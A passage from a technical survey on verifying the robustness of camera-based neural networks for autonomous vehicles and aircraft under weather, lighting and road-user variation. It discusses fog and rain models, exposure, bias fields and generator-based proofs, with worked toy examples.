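Even the order of the levels can be unreliable. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss et al., 2026) measured how much each level changes the image. The steps between levels were uneven, and for some corruptions the measured change did not rise steadily with the level. Two programs that offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5 produced different amounts of blur at the same level.

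Several benchmarks from 2026 use the fog equation, but their coefficients can't be reliably converted into a visibility in metres. *WeatherReasonSeg* (2026) sets b to 0.32 for light fog and 2.0 for heavy fog. If b were per metre, these values would mean a MOR of 9 m and 1.5 m, so the depths are presumably on some other scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) uses ten values from 0.05 to 0.14, with depths set by a fixed rule that depends on the image's resolution and not on the scene. *Lost in Fog* (2026) equates 0.3 with a visibility of about 500 m and 0.7 with about 100 m. Since b is inversely proportional to visibility, this fivefold drop in visibility should raise b fivefold, whatever the unit, but b only slightly more than doubles.

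Artificial weather can still help to choose between networks. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using both artificial corruptions and real photographs of bad weather. Across the networks, average performance on the artificial corruptions correlated with average performance on the real photographs at 0.759. For snow alone the correlation was 0.867, but for fog it was only 0.349. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than artificial fog did. The high correlation for snow means that networks that do well in artificial snow tend to do well in real snow, but it doesn't show how much real snow any of them can handle.

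Some benchmark designers calibrate severity with image statistics. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, requires its artificial rain and snow to fall within the range of real weather photographs on two statistics each. However, images with similar statistics can differ greatly in how difficult they are for a detector. In *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for search-and-rescue drones, smoke and dust at the highest severity reduce image contrast to almost the same value (0.0475 and 0.0489), but one detector finds 39% of the people in smoke and only 6% in dust. *AegisBench* also states severity in physical units where its models allow, but does not claim that its levels match real incidents.

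### The Capri limits for rain and snow

An engineer who wants a precondition for the Capri weather rows has to combine the separate models above and supply the missing limits.

| Effect | Constraint on the image | Origin of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Veil of distant raindrops | t of at least 0.93 at 50 m | ODD (10 mm/h) and the rain model |
| Rain streaks | Drops cover a pixel for at most 11% of the exposure | Drop size and exposure time, with high probability |
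| Wet paving | Any wetness from dry to soaked | ODD (allowed) and a model of the paving |
| Drops on the lens | None in front of the pedestrian | The engineer |
| Veil of falling snow | t of at least 0.74 at 50 m | ODD (moderate snow), with visibility treated as MOR |
| Nearby snowflakes | A flake can hide a pixel | No limit in the ODD |
| Snow on the ground | Any brightness from bare paving to white | "Small depths", which does not limit brightness |

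The three-pixel network from earlier shows how far this goes. It reports a pedestrian when the coat is brighter than the paving by more than 0.2, and in clear, dry conditions the difference is 0.39. Suppose that the pedestrian and the paving are 50 m away. The veil of rain multiplies the difference by 0.93, which leaves 0.363. In the worst case, black drops then cover the coat and white drops cover the paving, each for 11% of the exposure. The score becomes

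0.89 × 0.363 − 0.11 ≈ 0.21.

Wet paving only raises the score, so the network detects this pedestrian in all rain up to 10 mm/h, provided the lens is clear and no two large drops cross the same pixel during one exposure.

The result depends on the averaging interval, which the Capri ODD does not specify. An hourly average would allow a ten-minute burst at 60 mm/h, in which the transmission at 50 m falls to 0.78 and the worst score to 0.16, so the proof fails. This may be a false alarm, because neighbouring drops take their light from much the same surroundings, so they are unlikely to be black over the coat and white over the paving.

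For snow, the veil alone leaves a score of 0.29, which would be enough. But one flake of brightness 0.8 in front of the first paving pixel lowers the score to 0.18, and if snow makes the paving as bright as the coat, the score drops to zero. These failures are real, since the ODD permits both conditions. A network that recognises people by their shape might cope with a white path, but to prove it, the verifier would need a rule for which patches of the path can be white at the same time, and neither the snowfall class nor the depth limit provides one.

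## Lighting and what the camera does to it

The fog and rain models start from an object's brightness in clear air. That brightness depends on the light falling on the object and on the camera's settings. An ODD describes the light, in lux and degrees, but usually not the settings.

### What the illumination attributes determine

Illuminance, measured in lux, is the amount of light that reaches a surface. BSI's "day" category begins at 2,000 lux, and direct sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux, 50 times that threshold. BSI's limit for night is 1 lux, but street lamps commonly provide several. A lamp-lit path after dark therefore counts as night only if "ambient" illuminance excludes light from the lamps, and BSI does not specify whether it does.

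The sun's elevation and direction matter mainly because they affect shadows and glare. The Capri entry "day" covers elevations up to about 62° in London, the highest the sun reaches there. A 10 m tree casts a shadow 57 m long when the sun is at 10°, and less than 6 m long when it is at 60°. BSI's four directions for the sun are too coarse to locate the edge of a shadow.

Oktas measure cloud cover over the whole sky, but shadows depend on whether a cloud is in front of the sun. At 4 oktas, the path may be in full sun one minute and in shade the next. Only a fully overcast sky, 8 oktas, rules out sharp shadows from the sun. The Capri entry that permits artificial light does not limit the number, position or strength of the lamps.

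### From illuminance to a pixel value

Light passes through several stages before it becomes a number in an image.

1. A matte surface reflects a fraction ρ of the illuminance E. This fraction, the reflectance, is about 0.2 for grey paving and 0.8 for snow.
2. The lens passes some of this light to the sensor. A lens at f/2 delivers about ρE/16.
3. The sensor converts light into electrons for the exposure time t. For a pixel 3 µm wide behind this lens, a realistic round figure is ρ·E·t electrons, with E in lux and t in milliseconds.
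4. Noise enters, because light arrives at random. A pixel that collects N electrons on average typically varies by about √N.
5. The camera multiplies signal and noise by the gain g.
6. Values above the maximum clip to white. Suppose that the maximum is 10,000 electrons at a gain of 1.
7. The camera stores the result on a tone curve T, the brightening curve from the fog example (the power 1/2.2).

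With δ for the noise, the stored value is

x = T(min(1, g·(ρEt + δ)/10,000)).

If t and g were fixed, a range in lux would give a range of pixel values. For example, if paving has a value of 0.5 before the tone curve at 100,000 lux, it has a value of 0.01 at 2,000 lux. After the tone curve, the stored values run from 0.12 to 0.73, plus a margin for noise.

### Automatic exposure removes the link to lux

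Most cameras adjust t and g to keep the image's average brightness near a target. The table compares three photographs of the same paving. It also includes a cyclist crossing the view 10 m away at 5 m/s, and a lamp as bright as white paper under 8,000 lux. The focal length is 1,000 pixels.

| | 20,000 lux | 2,000 lux, longer exposure | 2,000 lux, higher gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure time | 0.5 ms | 5 ms | 0.5 ms |
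| Gain | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Paving before the tone curve | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Paving, stored value | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Noise relative to the paving's brightness | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.1% |
| Blur of the cyclist | 0.25 pixels | 2.5 pixels | 0.25 pixels |
| Lamp before the tone curve | 0.40 | 1 (clipped) | 1 (clipped) |

The paving looks equally bright in all three, although the light differs by a factor of ten. The other rows depend on how the camera compensates. *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (2022) demonstrated the trade-off between noise and blur with four stacked cameras that photographed the same scene simultaneously at different exposure times. The short exposures had severe noise, and the long ones blurred moving objects. An object detector run on the individual exposures produced false positives and inaccurate boxes.

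The algebra shows how completely the lux value can drop out. If the camera holds the average at m, and the light is even across a scene with average reflectance ρ̄, then a surface has the value

m·ρ/ρ̄

before the tone curve, apart from noise and clipping. E has cancelled, but the surroundings now matter. With m = 0.2, a coat of reflectance 0.6 has a value of 0.6 on grey paving (ρ̄ = 0.2) and 0.15 in a snow-covered park (ρ̄ = 0.8). Snow therefore makes the coat four times darker in the image without any change in the light on it.

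The cancellation stops when the camera reaches its limits. At 30 frames per second, the longest possible exposure is about 33 ms, which at 1 lux collects fewer than seven electrons from the paving. With a gain of 8, the paving has a value of 0.005, and the noise is about 39% of the signal. At night the image therefore depends almost entirely on lamps.

An engineer needs the camera's tone curve and exposure law to translate a lux range into pixel values. The exposure law is the rule by which the camera chooses t and g, including its limits and reaction time. *Camera Exposure Control for Robust Robot Vision with Noise-Aware Image Quality Assessment* (2019) reports that most approaches use either the camera's built-in algorithm or a fixed exposure time. Other approaches choose the exposure from image statistics such as gradients. *AdaptiveAE* (2025) balances noise against motion blur over several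 iterations. More elaborate exposure laws are harder to include in the observation process.

### The sets that verifiers accept

Verification studies usually skip these stages and change the stored values of a finished photograph. The table applies the four common sets to the three-pixel image (0.50, 0.52, 0.90), which passes if the toy network scores it above 0.2.

| Set | New pixel value | Toy network |
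|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | x + β | Score stays at 0.39 until the coat clips; fails for β above 0.29 |
| Contrast scaling | c·x | Fails for c below 0.51 |
| Gamma | x^γ | Fails for γ below about 0.41 |
| Bias field | x·M(i, j) + A(i, j) | Factors 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 across the image give 0.16, so it fails |

Contrast scaling can also stretch values around the image's mean μ, giving μ + c·(x − μ). In a bias field, M and A are smooth polynomials in the pixel's position (i, j). A third-order polynomial in two dimensions has 16 coefficients. If only the constant term is nonzero, the result is contrast scaling (in M) or a brightness shift (in A).

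Contrast scaling has the clearest physical meaning. With a power curve, halving the light multiplies every stored value by 0.5^(1/2.2), or 0.73, as long as nothing clips. A brightness shift does not correspond to any single change in the light, because adding 0.1 to a stored value of 0.1 means 4.6 times as much light, but adding it to 0.8 means only 1.3 times as much.

To verify such a set, engineers put a layer in front of the network, with β, c or the coefficients as its inputs. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) adds one neuron for the brightness shift, and can let each pixel vary slightly at the same time. Contrast is harder to combine with pixel noise, because the layer would have to multiply two unknowns and most verifiers support only linear operations. A ReLU network can clip values exactly, since 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) limits x to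 the range from 0 to 1.

Gamma appears less often. *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial from the verification research group VeriVITAL, includes it alongside bias fields. For a fixed photograph, each pixel value x becomes x^γ, which is exponential in γ, so a chord and a tangent can bound it, as they do for fog.

A verifier benefits from these small sets only if it tracks how the pixels change together. *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) proves that interval bound propagation, the simplest method, gives the same output bounds for a brightness shift of up to ε as for the whole norm ball of radius ε. For the toy network and ε = 0.1, this method would give a lower bound of 0.19 on the score and raise a false alarm, although no shift in that range changes the score.

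### Ranges and verified rates

Early work showed that verifying robustness to bias fields was tractable. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) analysed networks with up to 6.5 million ReLUs. A benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) then replaced the 3,072 input values of a small colour photograph with 16 coefficients.

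Henriksen and Lomuscio measured how many test photographs a verifier could certify under third-order multiplicative fields. They compared an ordinary network with networks they had trained to withstand such fields.

| Radius ε | Ordinary training | Training against bias fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% | 81.3% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 75.1% |
| 40 | 0% | 62.9% |

The special training reduced accuracy on unchanged photographs from 82.9% to 76.6% at the largest radius. The paper gives no unit for ε. If ε = 40 means 40%, the constant term alone scales stored values by 0.6 to 1.4, which corresponds to a 6.5-fold range of light under the usual tone curve, compared with a 50-fold range for daylight.

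Other studies used narrower ranges. *VerifIoU* (2024) tried shifts of up to 0.02, about five grey levels, on a network that locates runways. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) varied brightness at random between 80% and 120% and checked five specifications of driving networks. The NvidiaNet architecture failed one of them, although every network had met all five when brightness was not varied. A narrow range could be enough for a camera with automatic exposure, but only if someone has measured how far the exposure strays from its target.

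More recently, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam, in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, verified four small networks that classify 28-by-28-pixel X-rays and skin photographs. Two verifiers each checked 20 images per network. They certified about 66% of cases for shifts of up to 5 grey levels and 39% for shifts of up to 10. For one convolutional X-ray network, the certified share fell from 78% to 15%. These figures are approximate because the paper's two tallies differ by up to 15 of its 640 verification runs.

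DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude that brightness shifts reveal more severe failures than independent pixel noise, but they mostly used larger limits for brightness (5 and 10 grey levels) than for noise (1 to 5). At equal limits, the norm ball of allowed noise contains every brightness shift, so any failure that a brightness shift causes is also possible under pixel noise.

### Shadows, glare, headlights and tunnels

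All four sets contain only changes that are smooth across the image, whereas a cast shadow has a sharp edge. On a clear day, sunlit paving can receive ten times as much light as shaded paving, so a shadow can multiply stored values by about 0.35 within a pixel or two. Henriksen and Lomuscio's limits allow a bias field's factor to differ by at most ε between any two points of the image.

In the toy image, a shadow that falls only on the coat lowers the coat's value to 0.32 and the score to −0.19. The Capri ODD permits a pedestrian in the shade beside a sunlit path, so this is a real failure within the ODD. A proof of robustness to uniform changes in brightness would not have revealed it, however wide the range.

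An engineer could calculate where a shadow falls from the sun's position and the shape of the object that casts it, but that object may be outside the picture. The shadow's edge also crosses pixels as the sun moves, so the verifier has to split the range of sun positions, as it does for lane markings on a curve. The alternative is to let each pixel be either sunlit or shaded, but the input set would then include shadows that camouflage a pedestrian.

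The sun's disc is about 46,000 times as bright as white paper facing it, so when the sun is low, even a little scattering in the lens can add a visible veil of glare. An additive bias field can approximate a smooth veil but not the sharp spots and streaks produced by reflections between lens elements. The position of these spots and streaks depends on the lens design, and dirt on the glass adds more scattering. The sun's elevation and direction indicate when glare is possible, but not how strong it will be.

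An oncoming headlamp clips to white as it moves through the image, and it also raises the illuminance at the camera. A main beam of 20,000 candela, which is ordinary for a car, produces 50 lux at 20 m. A light sensor on the vehicle could therefore register the end of "night" whenever a car approaches.

At a tunnel exit, no single exposure suits the whole scene. Suppose the light level is 100 lux in the tunnel and 20,000 lux on the road outside. An exposure of 20 ms with a gain of 5 gives the tunnel's paving a value of 0.2. The same paving outside would need a value of 40, so it clips to 1. A pedestrian's coat out there also clips to 1, which leaves no contrast between the two, and no network can recover it from that frame. The camera adapts over the next few frames, so the image depends on earlier light as well as on current conditions. BSI mentions rapid changes in shadowing and glare as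 harmful, but the taxonomy has no attribute for the rate of change.

### Darkness and fog together

Proving a property for each attribute separately does not prove it for their combination. Suppose the pixel values in the toy image are amounts of light, everything is 20 m away, and the average brightness and airlight are both 0.5. Fog with a MOR of about 117 m lets 60% of the light through, and dusk reduces daylight to 60% of its earlier value.

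The order in which an engineer applies the two effects changes the result. Fog followed by darkening turns a brightness J into

0.6 × (0.6J + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.36J + 0.12.

Darkening followed by fog gives

0.6 × 0.6J + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.36J + 0.20.

The first describes fog lit only by daylight, so the fog dims with everything else, while the second describes fog that street lamps keep bright as the pedestrian and the paving get darker. The difference matters because automatic exposure restores the average to 0.5 in both cases.

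| Condition | Average before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fog by day | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Dusk without fog | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Fog at dusk, no lamps | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Fog at dusk, lit by street lamps | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The network passes the first three cases, so separate proofs for fog alone and dusk alone would have succeeded, but it fails the fourth. The lamp-lit fog raises the average brightness, so the camera brightens the image less and recovers less of the lost contrast.

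BSI tells developers to consider combinations of weather attributes, and the Capri ODD permits night, rain, snow and artificial light at the same time. Verifying conditions jointly is harder than verifying each one separately, partly because the darkness factor is multiplied by the fog's transmission, which creates another product of two unknowns.

Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, measured how verification results change when blur is combined with independent pixel noise, two effects a camera can easily produce in low light. For horizontal motion blur alone, one verifier proved 135 of 300 cases. When they also let each pixel vary by up to 0.04, it proved only 50 and found counterexamples in 206. They note that the order of the two effects matters here too. In a camera, noise enters after the motion blur, so the noise stays sharp,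 whereas blurring a photograph after adding noise would smooth the noise away.

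## Road users and surroundings: renderers and learned image generators

The Capri ODD permits vulnerable road users, animals and non-motorised agents, and BSI's taxonomy adds vegetation and street furniture. Any of these may appear in an image, but unlike fog or lane width, none has a formula for its effect on the pixels.

### Why a class of objects gives no formula

The obvious specification for pedestrian detection is

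for all x, if x shows a pedestrian, then f(x) = "pedestrian".

A verifier needs the precondition "x shows a pedestrian" written as a rule about pixel brightness values. Nobody can write that rule, and if someone could, it would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector and the network f would be unnecessary.

A second trained network, h, could serve as the precondition, but the proof would then show only that f reports a pedestrian wherever h does. If both networks miss people in wheelchairs, the proof still succeeds, because the precondition excludes images in which h detects no pedestrian. A vision-language model, which scores how well an image matches a written description, could be used as h for a wider range of conditions, but it would have the same weakness.

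Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, similarly argue that nobody can precisely define the set of images showing a car 5 m ahead, because those images vary with the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. Even in the toy image, a white bollard in place of the coat could produce the same three numbers.

Starting from the scene avoids this problem. When a program draws a pedestrian into an image, the correct answer is known in advance, so nothing has to recognise the pedestrian. The difficulty is then building a program that can draw every pedestrian the ODD permits.

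### What can be parameterised

Some properties of a road user, such as height and distance from the camera, are numbers. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall appears 85 pixels high at 20 m. If an engineer allows heights from 1 to 2 m and distances from 5 to 30 m, the person's image is between 33 and 400 pixels high. The Capri ODD gives no such ranges, and its entry for animals covers anything from a goose to a horse.

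| Property | Description in numbers | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | An integer | The ODD sets no maximum |
| Position and heading | Two coordinates and an angle per agent | Parameters multiply with the number of agents |
| Speed | One number per agent | Hardly visible in a single frame |
| Size | Height and width | The ODD sets no range |
| Pose | Dozens of joint angles | Most combinations are impossible for a real body |
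| Clothing, fur, foliage | No complete list of parameters | Unlimited variety |
| Occlusion | Follows from the other objects | Can change the correct answer |

Two position coordinates, heading, speed and height make five parameters per person, so ten people need 50. Pose adds up to 60 more per person for a jointed figure with 20 joints and up to three angles at each. A box of joint angles also includes poses that no pedestrian could manage, and a verifier would have to check those too.

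No list of clothing parameters is complete, because a pedestrian may wear a carnival costume or carry a mattress. For occlusion, the engineer has to choose a minimum visible share of the body, much like the minimum amount of paint for a worn lane marking. Without one, it is unclear whether the network should have to report a pedestrian when a hedge hides everything but one hand.

### Scene descriptions and renderers

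Scene-description languages let engineers write down the properties that have numbers and leave the rest to a renderer. A well-known example is Scenic, which came out of the University of California, Berkeley. A simplified description in its style looks like this:

```
ego = new Car
person = new Pedestrian ahead of ego by Range(5, 30),
    facing Range(0, 360) deg
```

Each run draws a distance and a heading at random and discards the scene if it breaks any stated requirement. Otherwise, it passes the scene to a simulator such as CARLA, which picks a figure from its library and renders the image. Many ODD rules can be written in this format, including those that link attributes.

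The result is a set of tests. If a network passes all n random scenes, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 scenes give a limit of about 0.1%. The limit applies only to scenes drawn with the same probabilities from the same library, and it doesn't rule out failure in any particular scene.

Proofs are rare because a renderer is a large program. For each pixel, it finds which of many thousands of triangles is in front and looks up the colour in a texture file. Verifiers have no good way to bound the result over a range of scenes, except for scenes as simple as Yang and Rinard's road or Santa Cruz and Shoukry's runway, which consist of a few lines on flat ground. Even an exact proof for a full renderer would cover only the pedestrian models in its library, such as 50 people with one outfit each.

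### A trained generator in front of the network

A trained image generator is easier to analyse because it is itself a neural network. The usual choice has been a conditional generative adversarial network, or conditional GAN. A generator that produces images and a discriminator that distinguishes them from real ones are trained against each other. The generator receives the state, such as the distance to a car, and a few random numbers called latent variables, which represent everything else that affects the image.

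For the composition of the generator g and the network f, the verifier checks that

for all s in a cell and all z in a box Z, f(g(s, z)) is acceptable for s.

Here, s is the state and z contains the latent variables. The specification about the car becomes a statement about all images that one particular generator can produce for a distance of 5 m.

In the toy case, suppose a generator has learned from photographs of people in pale coats. On a dry path it draws a coat of brightness 0.85 + 0.10z, with z between −1 and 1. The lowest score is 0.75 − 0.51 = 0.24, so the network provably detects every pedestrian the generator can draw. A real pedestrian in a coat of brightness 0.60 scores 0.09, and the network misses them. The proof is still correct, because no permitted z produces that coat.

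The first full study of this kind, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), verified a controller that steers a light aircraft along a runway using a camera on its wing. A network estimates the aircraft's offset p from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. The steering angle is then −0.74p − 0.44θ.

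They took 10,000 images of a 200 m stretch of one runway from the flight simulator X-Plane and reduced them to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. Their generator takes as inputs p, θ and two latent variables meant to capture changes along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Because most verifiers could not handle the original GAN, they trained a smaller network with four layers of 256 units to imitate it.

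The proof has four steps.

1. Divide offsets of up to 11 m and heading errors of up to 30°, on either side, into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next.
4. Follow these transitions backwards from the runway's edges to find the unsafe starts, and forwards from a chosen set of starts to find where the aircraft ends up.

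Katz and colleagues checked two properties. The first is that the aircraft never leaves the runway, which extends 10 m to either side of the centreline. This holds from any starting offset on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for starts near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. The second is that the controller steers the aircraft towards the centre. Starting from any offset on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

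The analysis took a lot of computation even for 128 pixels. Cai and colleagues needed 51 hours to analyse the same system with a more precise method, and 3,955 hours with a version that joins two control steps into one network. That version reduced the final region to 240 cells, compared with 661 for the original method.

Their own benchmark is the emergency braking system that Akinwande and colleagues later resolved. In the colour version, with the controller running at 10 Hz, they decided 92% of the cells in 3,609 hours. Running the controller less often made proofs easier, but the car drove slightly worse. In the greyscale version, the undecided share fell from 38.7% at 20 Hz to 7.4% at 10 Hz, because approximation errors built up over fewer steps.

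### SEVIN: regions labelled by steering commands

Parameshwaran and Wang applied the idea to a road vehicle in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Their framework, SEVIN, replaces the GAN with a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a few latent variables and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Verification requires only the decoder, which serves as the generator.

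The images come from a car that drives itself around a track in CARLA. After processing that keeps mainly the lane markings, they measure 80 by 64 greyscale pixels, or 5,120 values, which the encoder reduces to eight. None of the eight has a prescribed meaning, so there is no input for "bend to the left" that an engineer could limit. Parameshwaran and Wang therefore build regions from examples:

1. Choose a range of steering commands, such as all commands to the left.
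2. Collect the images that go with those commands and encode them.
3. Keep the points within two standard deviations of their mean, take the smallest convex shape that contains them, and enlarge it slightly to include edge cases.
4. Join the decoder to the steering network and check that every point in the region produces a command in the chosen range.

They checked five properties. Two require the steering command to have the correct sign, so that the "left" region never yields a command to the right, or vice versa. The other three require commands from −0.4 to −0.1, from −0.1 to 0.1, and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the matching regions. For clean images, the verifier proved all five for both steering networks, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18, in 0.37 to 0.82 seconds each. Checking the two sign properties directly on pixels took 3 to 5 seconds, about 7 to 11 times as long as with the decoder.

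With brightness variation, ResNet18 passed every property at ±40% but failed two at ±50%. For motion blur, the paper's text and results table differ. According to the text, NvidiaNet failed one property at both levels tested, and ResNet18 began to fail at the strongest level. According to the table, NvidiaNet passed at the weaker level and ResNet18 passed at every level.

The speed is impressive, but the labelling brings back the circularity. The formal definition assigns an image to the "left" region if the steering network itself steers left on it. If the network wrongly steers left on some images of a right-hand bend, those images belong to the "left" region and the property holds for them. Elsewhere the paper describes the labels as commands recorded from the simulator's autopilot. That reading is better because it makes the autopilot the standard of correctness, but the region still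 depends on what the autopilot did and not on the shape of the road. Under either reading, the proof is useful because it shows that the network's output stays in range between the examples as well as at them.

The regions may also be small. In an eight-dimensional normal distribution with the same spread in each direction, only about 14% of samples lie within two standard deviations of the mean, compared with 95% in one dimension, because samples are rarely close to the mean in every direction at once.

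### What the latent variables cover

An engineer can turn an ODD into a box of generator inputs only if they know what each input does. The table lists the inputs used in five studies, other than the vehicle's own state. Two of the studies try to avoid latent variables that have no meaning.

| Study | Inputs besides the state | Range in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, taxiing | Two latent variables | −0.8 to 0.8, after training on −1 to 1 |
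| Cai and colleagues, braking | Four latent variables | −0.01 to 0.01, after training on a standard normal distribution |
| SEVIN, steering | Eight latent variables (no separate state) | Within two standard deviations of each region's mean, slightly enlarged |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour braking | Height of the sun | 0° to 90° |
| Geng and colleagues, braking and three simple games | None | One image per state |

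The range in the braking benchmark is very narrow. A value from a standard normal distribution falls between −0.01 and 0.01 about 0.8% of the time, and all four values do so about four times in a billion. The proof therefore covers almost none of the variation that the generator learned. In the toy generator, the same range for z would leave only coats with a brightness between 0.849 and 0.851. Akinwande and colleagues kept this range for the greyscale version, so their complete result for all 10,000 cells covers changes in distance and speed while the appearance of the scene stays almost fixed.

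Katz and colleagues kept 64% of their latent square. They removed the margin after finding in their initial results that the generator often produced images with visible defects there. The change is sensible, but it means they adjusted the input set after seeing verification results.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) propose dropping latent variables. They argue that a variable without a physical meaning forces engineers to choose wide limits, which admit far more images than the camera produces. Their generator draws exactly one image for each state, and the resulting bounds on how well the system meets its specification were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. However, the proof covers only a single appearance, which for a pedestrian would mean one person in one coat under one sky. The braking benchmark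 suggests that engineers may also choose limits that are too narrow when variables have no physical meaning.

Akinwande and colleagues replace the latent variables with named physical quantities, which suits an ODD much better. In their colour generator, the state determines where things are in the image, and the height of the sun brightens or dims a small number of patterns that the generator combines into the picture. The generator can fade a shadow in or out but can't move its edge along the ground as the sun rises. Clothing has no equivalent of sun height, so for road users an engineer would first have to find suitable quantities.

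Like the fog proofs of Ghalan and colleagues, these proofs let conditions change freely from one frame to the next. For the braking system, they allow the sun to move from the horizon to the zenith in a twentieth of a second, and this freedom makes a proof harder to obtain than necessary.

### More realistic generators

The generators that produce the most realistic images of people are much larger than any in these studies. Diffusion models often have hundreds of millions of parameters or more, whereas the colour generator of Akinwande and colleagues has 28,591. A diffusion model also starts from random noise and runs its network many times, removing a little of the noise each time. A verifier would have to propagate a whole set of inputs through every pass, and its bounds would loosen each time.

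Their experiments indicate how quickly the computation needed for verification rises. They first considered the GAN that Cai and colleagues had built for colour images, which has 3.86 million parameters and uses attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of an image. The resulting verification problem did not fit in the memory of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. They also compared networks for estimating the distance to the obstacle. In 10 GPU-hours they could verify 120 cells with a small convolutional network, but only 10 with a larger one that uses attention. The larger network was more accurate, however, with an average error of 0.17 m compared with 0.38 m for the smaller one.

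### Measuring the gap to real images

A proof about generated images would carry over to the camera if one condition held: for every real image o taken in state s, some z in Z satisfies

|f(o) − f(g(s, z))| ≤ ε.

The network's output on a real image would then be within ε of an output that the proof covers, so a proof with a margin of ε would be enough. Parameshwaran and Wang explicitly assume a version of this condition, with a target for ε of about 1% of the steering command. Nobody can confirm the condition for all real images, since that would again require a definition of the set. Researchers have instead measured the gap on samples, in three ways.

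Katz and colleagues measure how close the generator can get to each training image. For an image taken in a known state, a verifier searches all values of the latent variables for the most similar generated image. The distance is 1 if the two images differ only in one pixel that is white in one and black in the other. Recall, meaning how much of the real variety the generator can reproduce, is measured as the share of training images within a chosen distance of some generated image.

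The measure exposed a serious defect in one candidate generator, which drew only views from between the dashes of the centreline, without the dashes themselves. A proof with that generator would have missed a common sight on the runway. For the chosen generator, the worst match was an image near the edge of the state space, with the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. But all the images came from the same stretch of runway in the same simulator, so the measure can't detect variation missing from the data, such as other weather or times of day.

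Akinwande and colleagues compare generated frames with simulated frames that they did not use to train their generators. They report the root-mean-square error and structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images and falls when shapes and edges differ.

| Task and generator | Parameters | Error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, small GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
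| Taxiing, Akinwande and colleagues | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking in greyscale, GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking in greyscale, Akinwande and colleagues | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking in colour, GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking in colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The GANs for the braking scene reproduce its average brightness but lose much of its structure. For an ODD, the difference between the tasks matters more than the difference between the generators. Errors rise sharply from a nearly empty runway to a street with a single stationary car, and a path with people, dogs and trees would be even harder to generate.

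Another approach compares the network's outputs on the generated and camera images. Geng and colleagues argue that a generated image needs to match the camera image only in the features the controller responds to. They cover small patches of each image in turn, record how much the steering or braking command changes, and give the patches with the largest effect more weight in training. They also penalise the generator directly when its image leads to a different command from the camera image.

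This uses a small generator's capacity on what affects the controller's command. However, the training minimises an average over many states, which can hide a large error in a rare state, whereas the condition above concerns the worst case. The generator also learns to suit one controller, and an unrealistic image can still produce the right command. Akinwande and colleagues fit their generator to the images alone, so its errors are less likely to favour the network under test.

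The discrepancy can also be in the label. If a generator is given a distance of 20 m but draws a car at 25 m, the proof uses the wrong distance as the correct answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that addresses this case. It connects a generator, which takes a distance and four latent variables, to a discriminator that estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Since the discriminator is also a trained network, a successful proof again shows only that the two networks are consistent with each other.

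All of these measurements compare a generator with a simulator. The taxiing images come from X-Plane and the driving images from CARLA, so the gap between simulator and camera images remains unmeasured. The generated images show a runway, lane markings, a stationary vehicle and a few simple games, but no pedestrians or animals, so they provide little evidence about the open classes in the Capri ODD.

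### The case for a partial guarantee

Researchers who use generators accept that the resulting guarantees are partial. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* calls the dependence on the generator's quality an obvious limitation, but argues that a verification attempt is informative whether it succeeds or fails. Success identifies a large class of inputs on which the network is reliable, while failure may reveal inputs for which the generator had too little training and can be improved with more data.

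A proof for a norm ball covers every image in an exactly defined set, but Katz and colleagues object that noise does not include changes such as different lighting or skid marks on the runway. A generator can include such changes if they occur in its training data. The proof then also covers the infinitely many images between the examples, which ordinary testing cannot cover.

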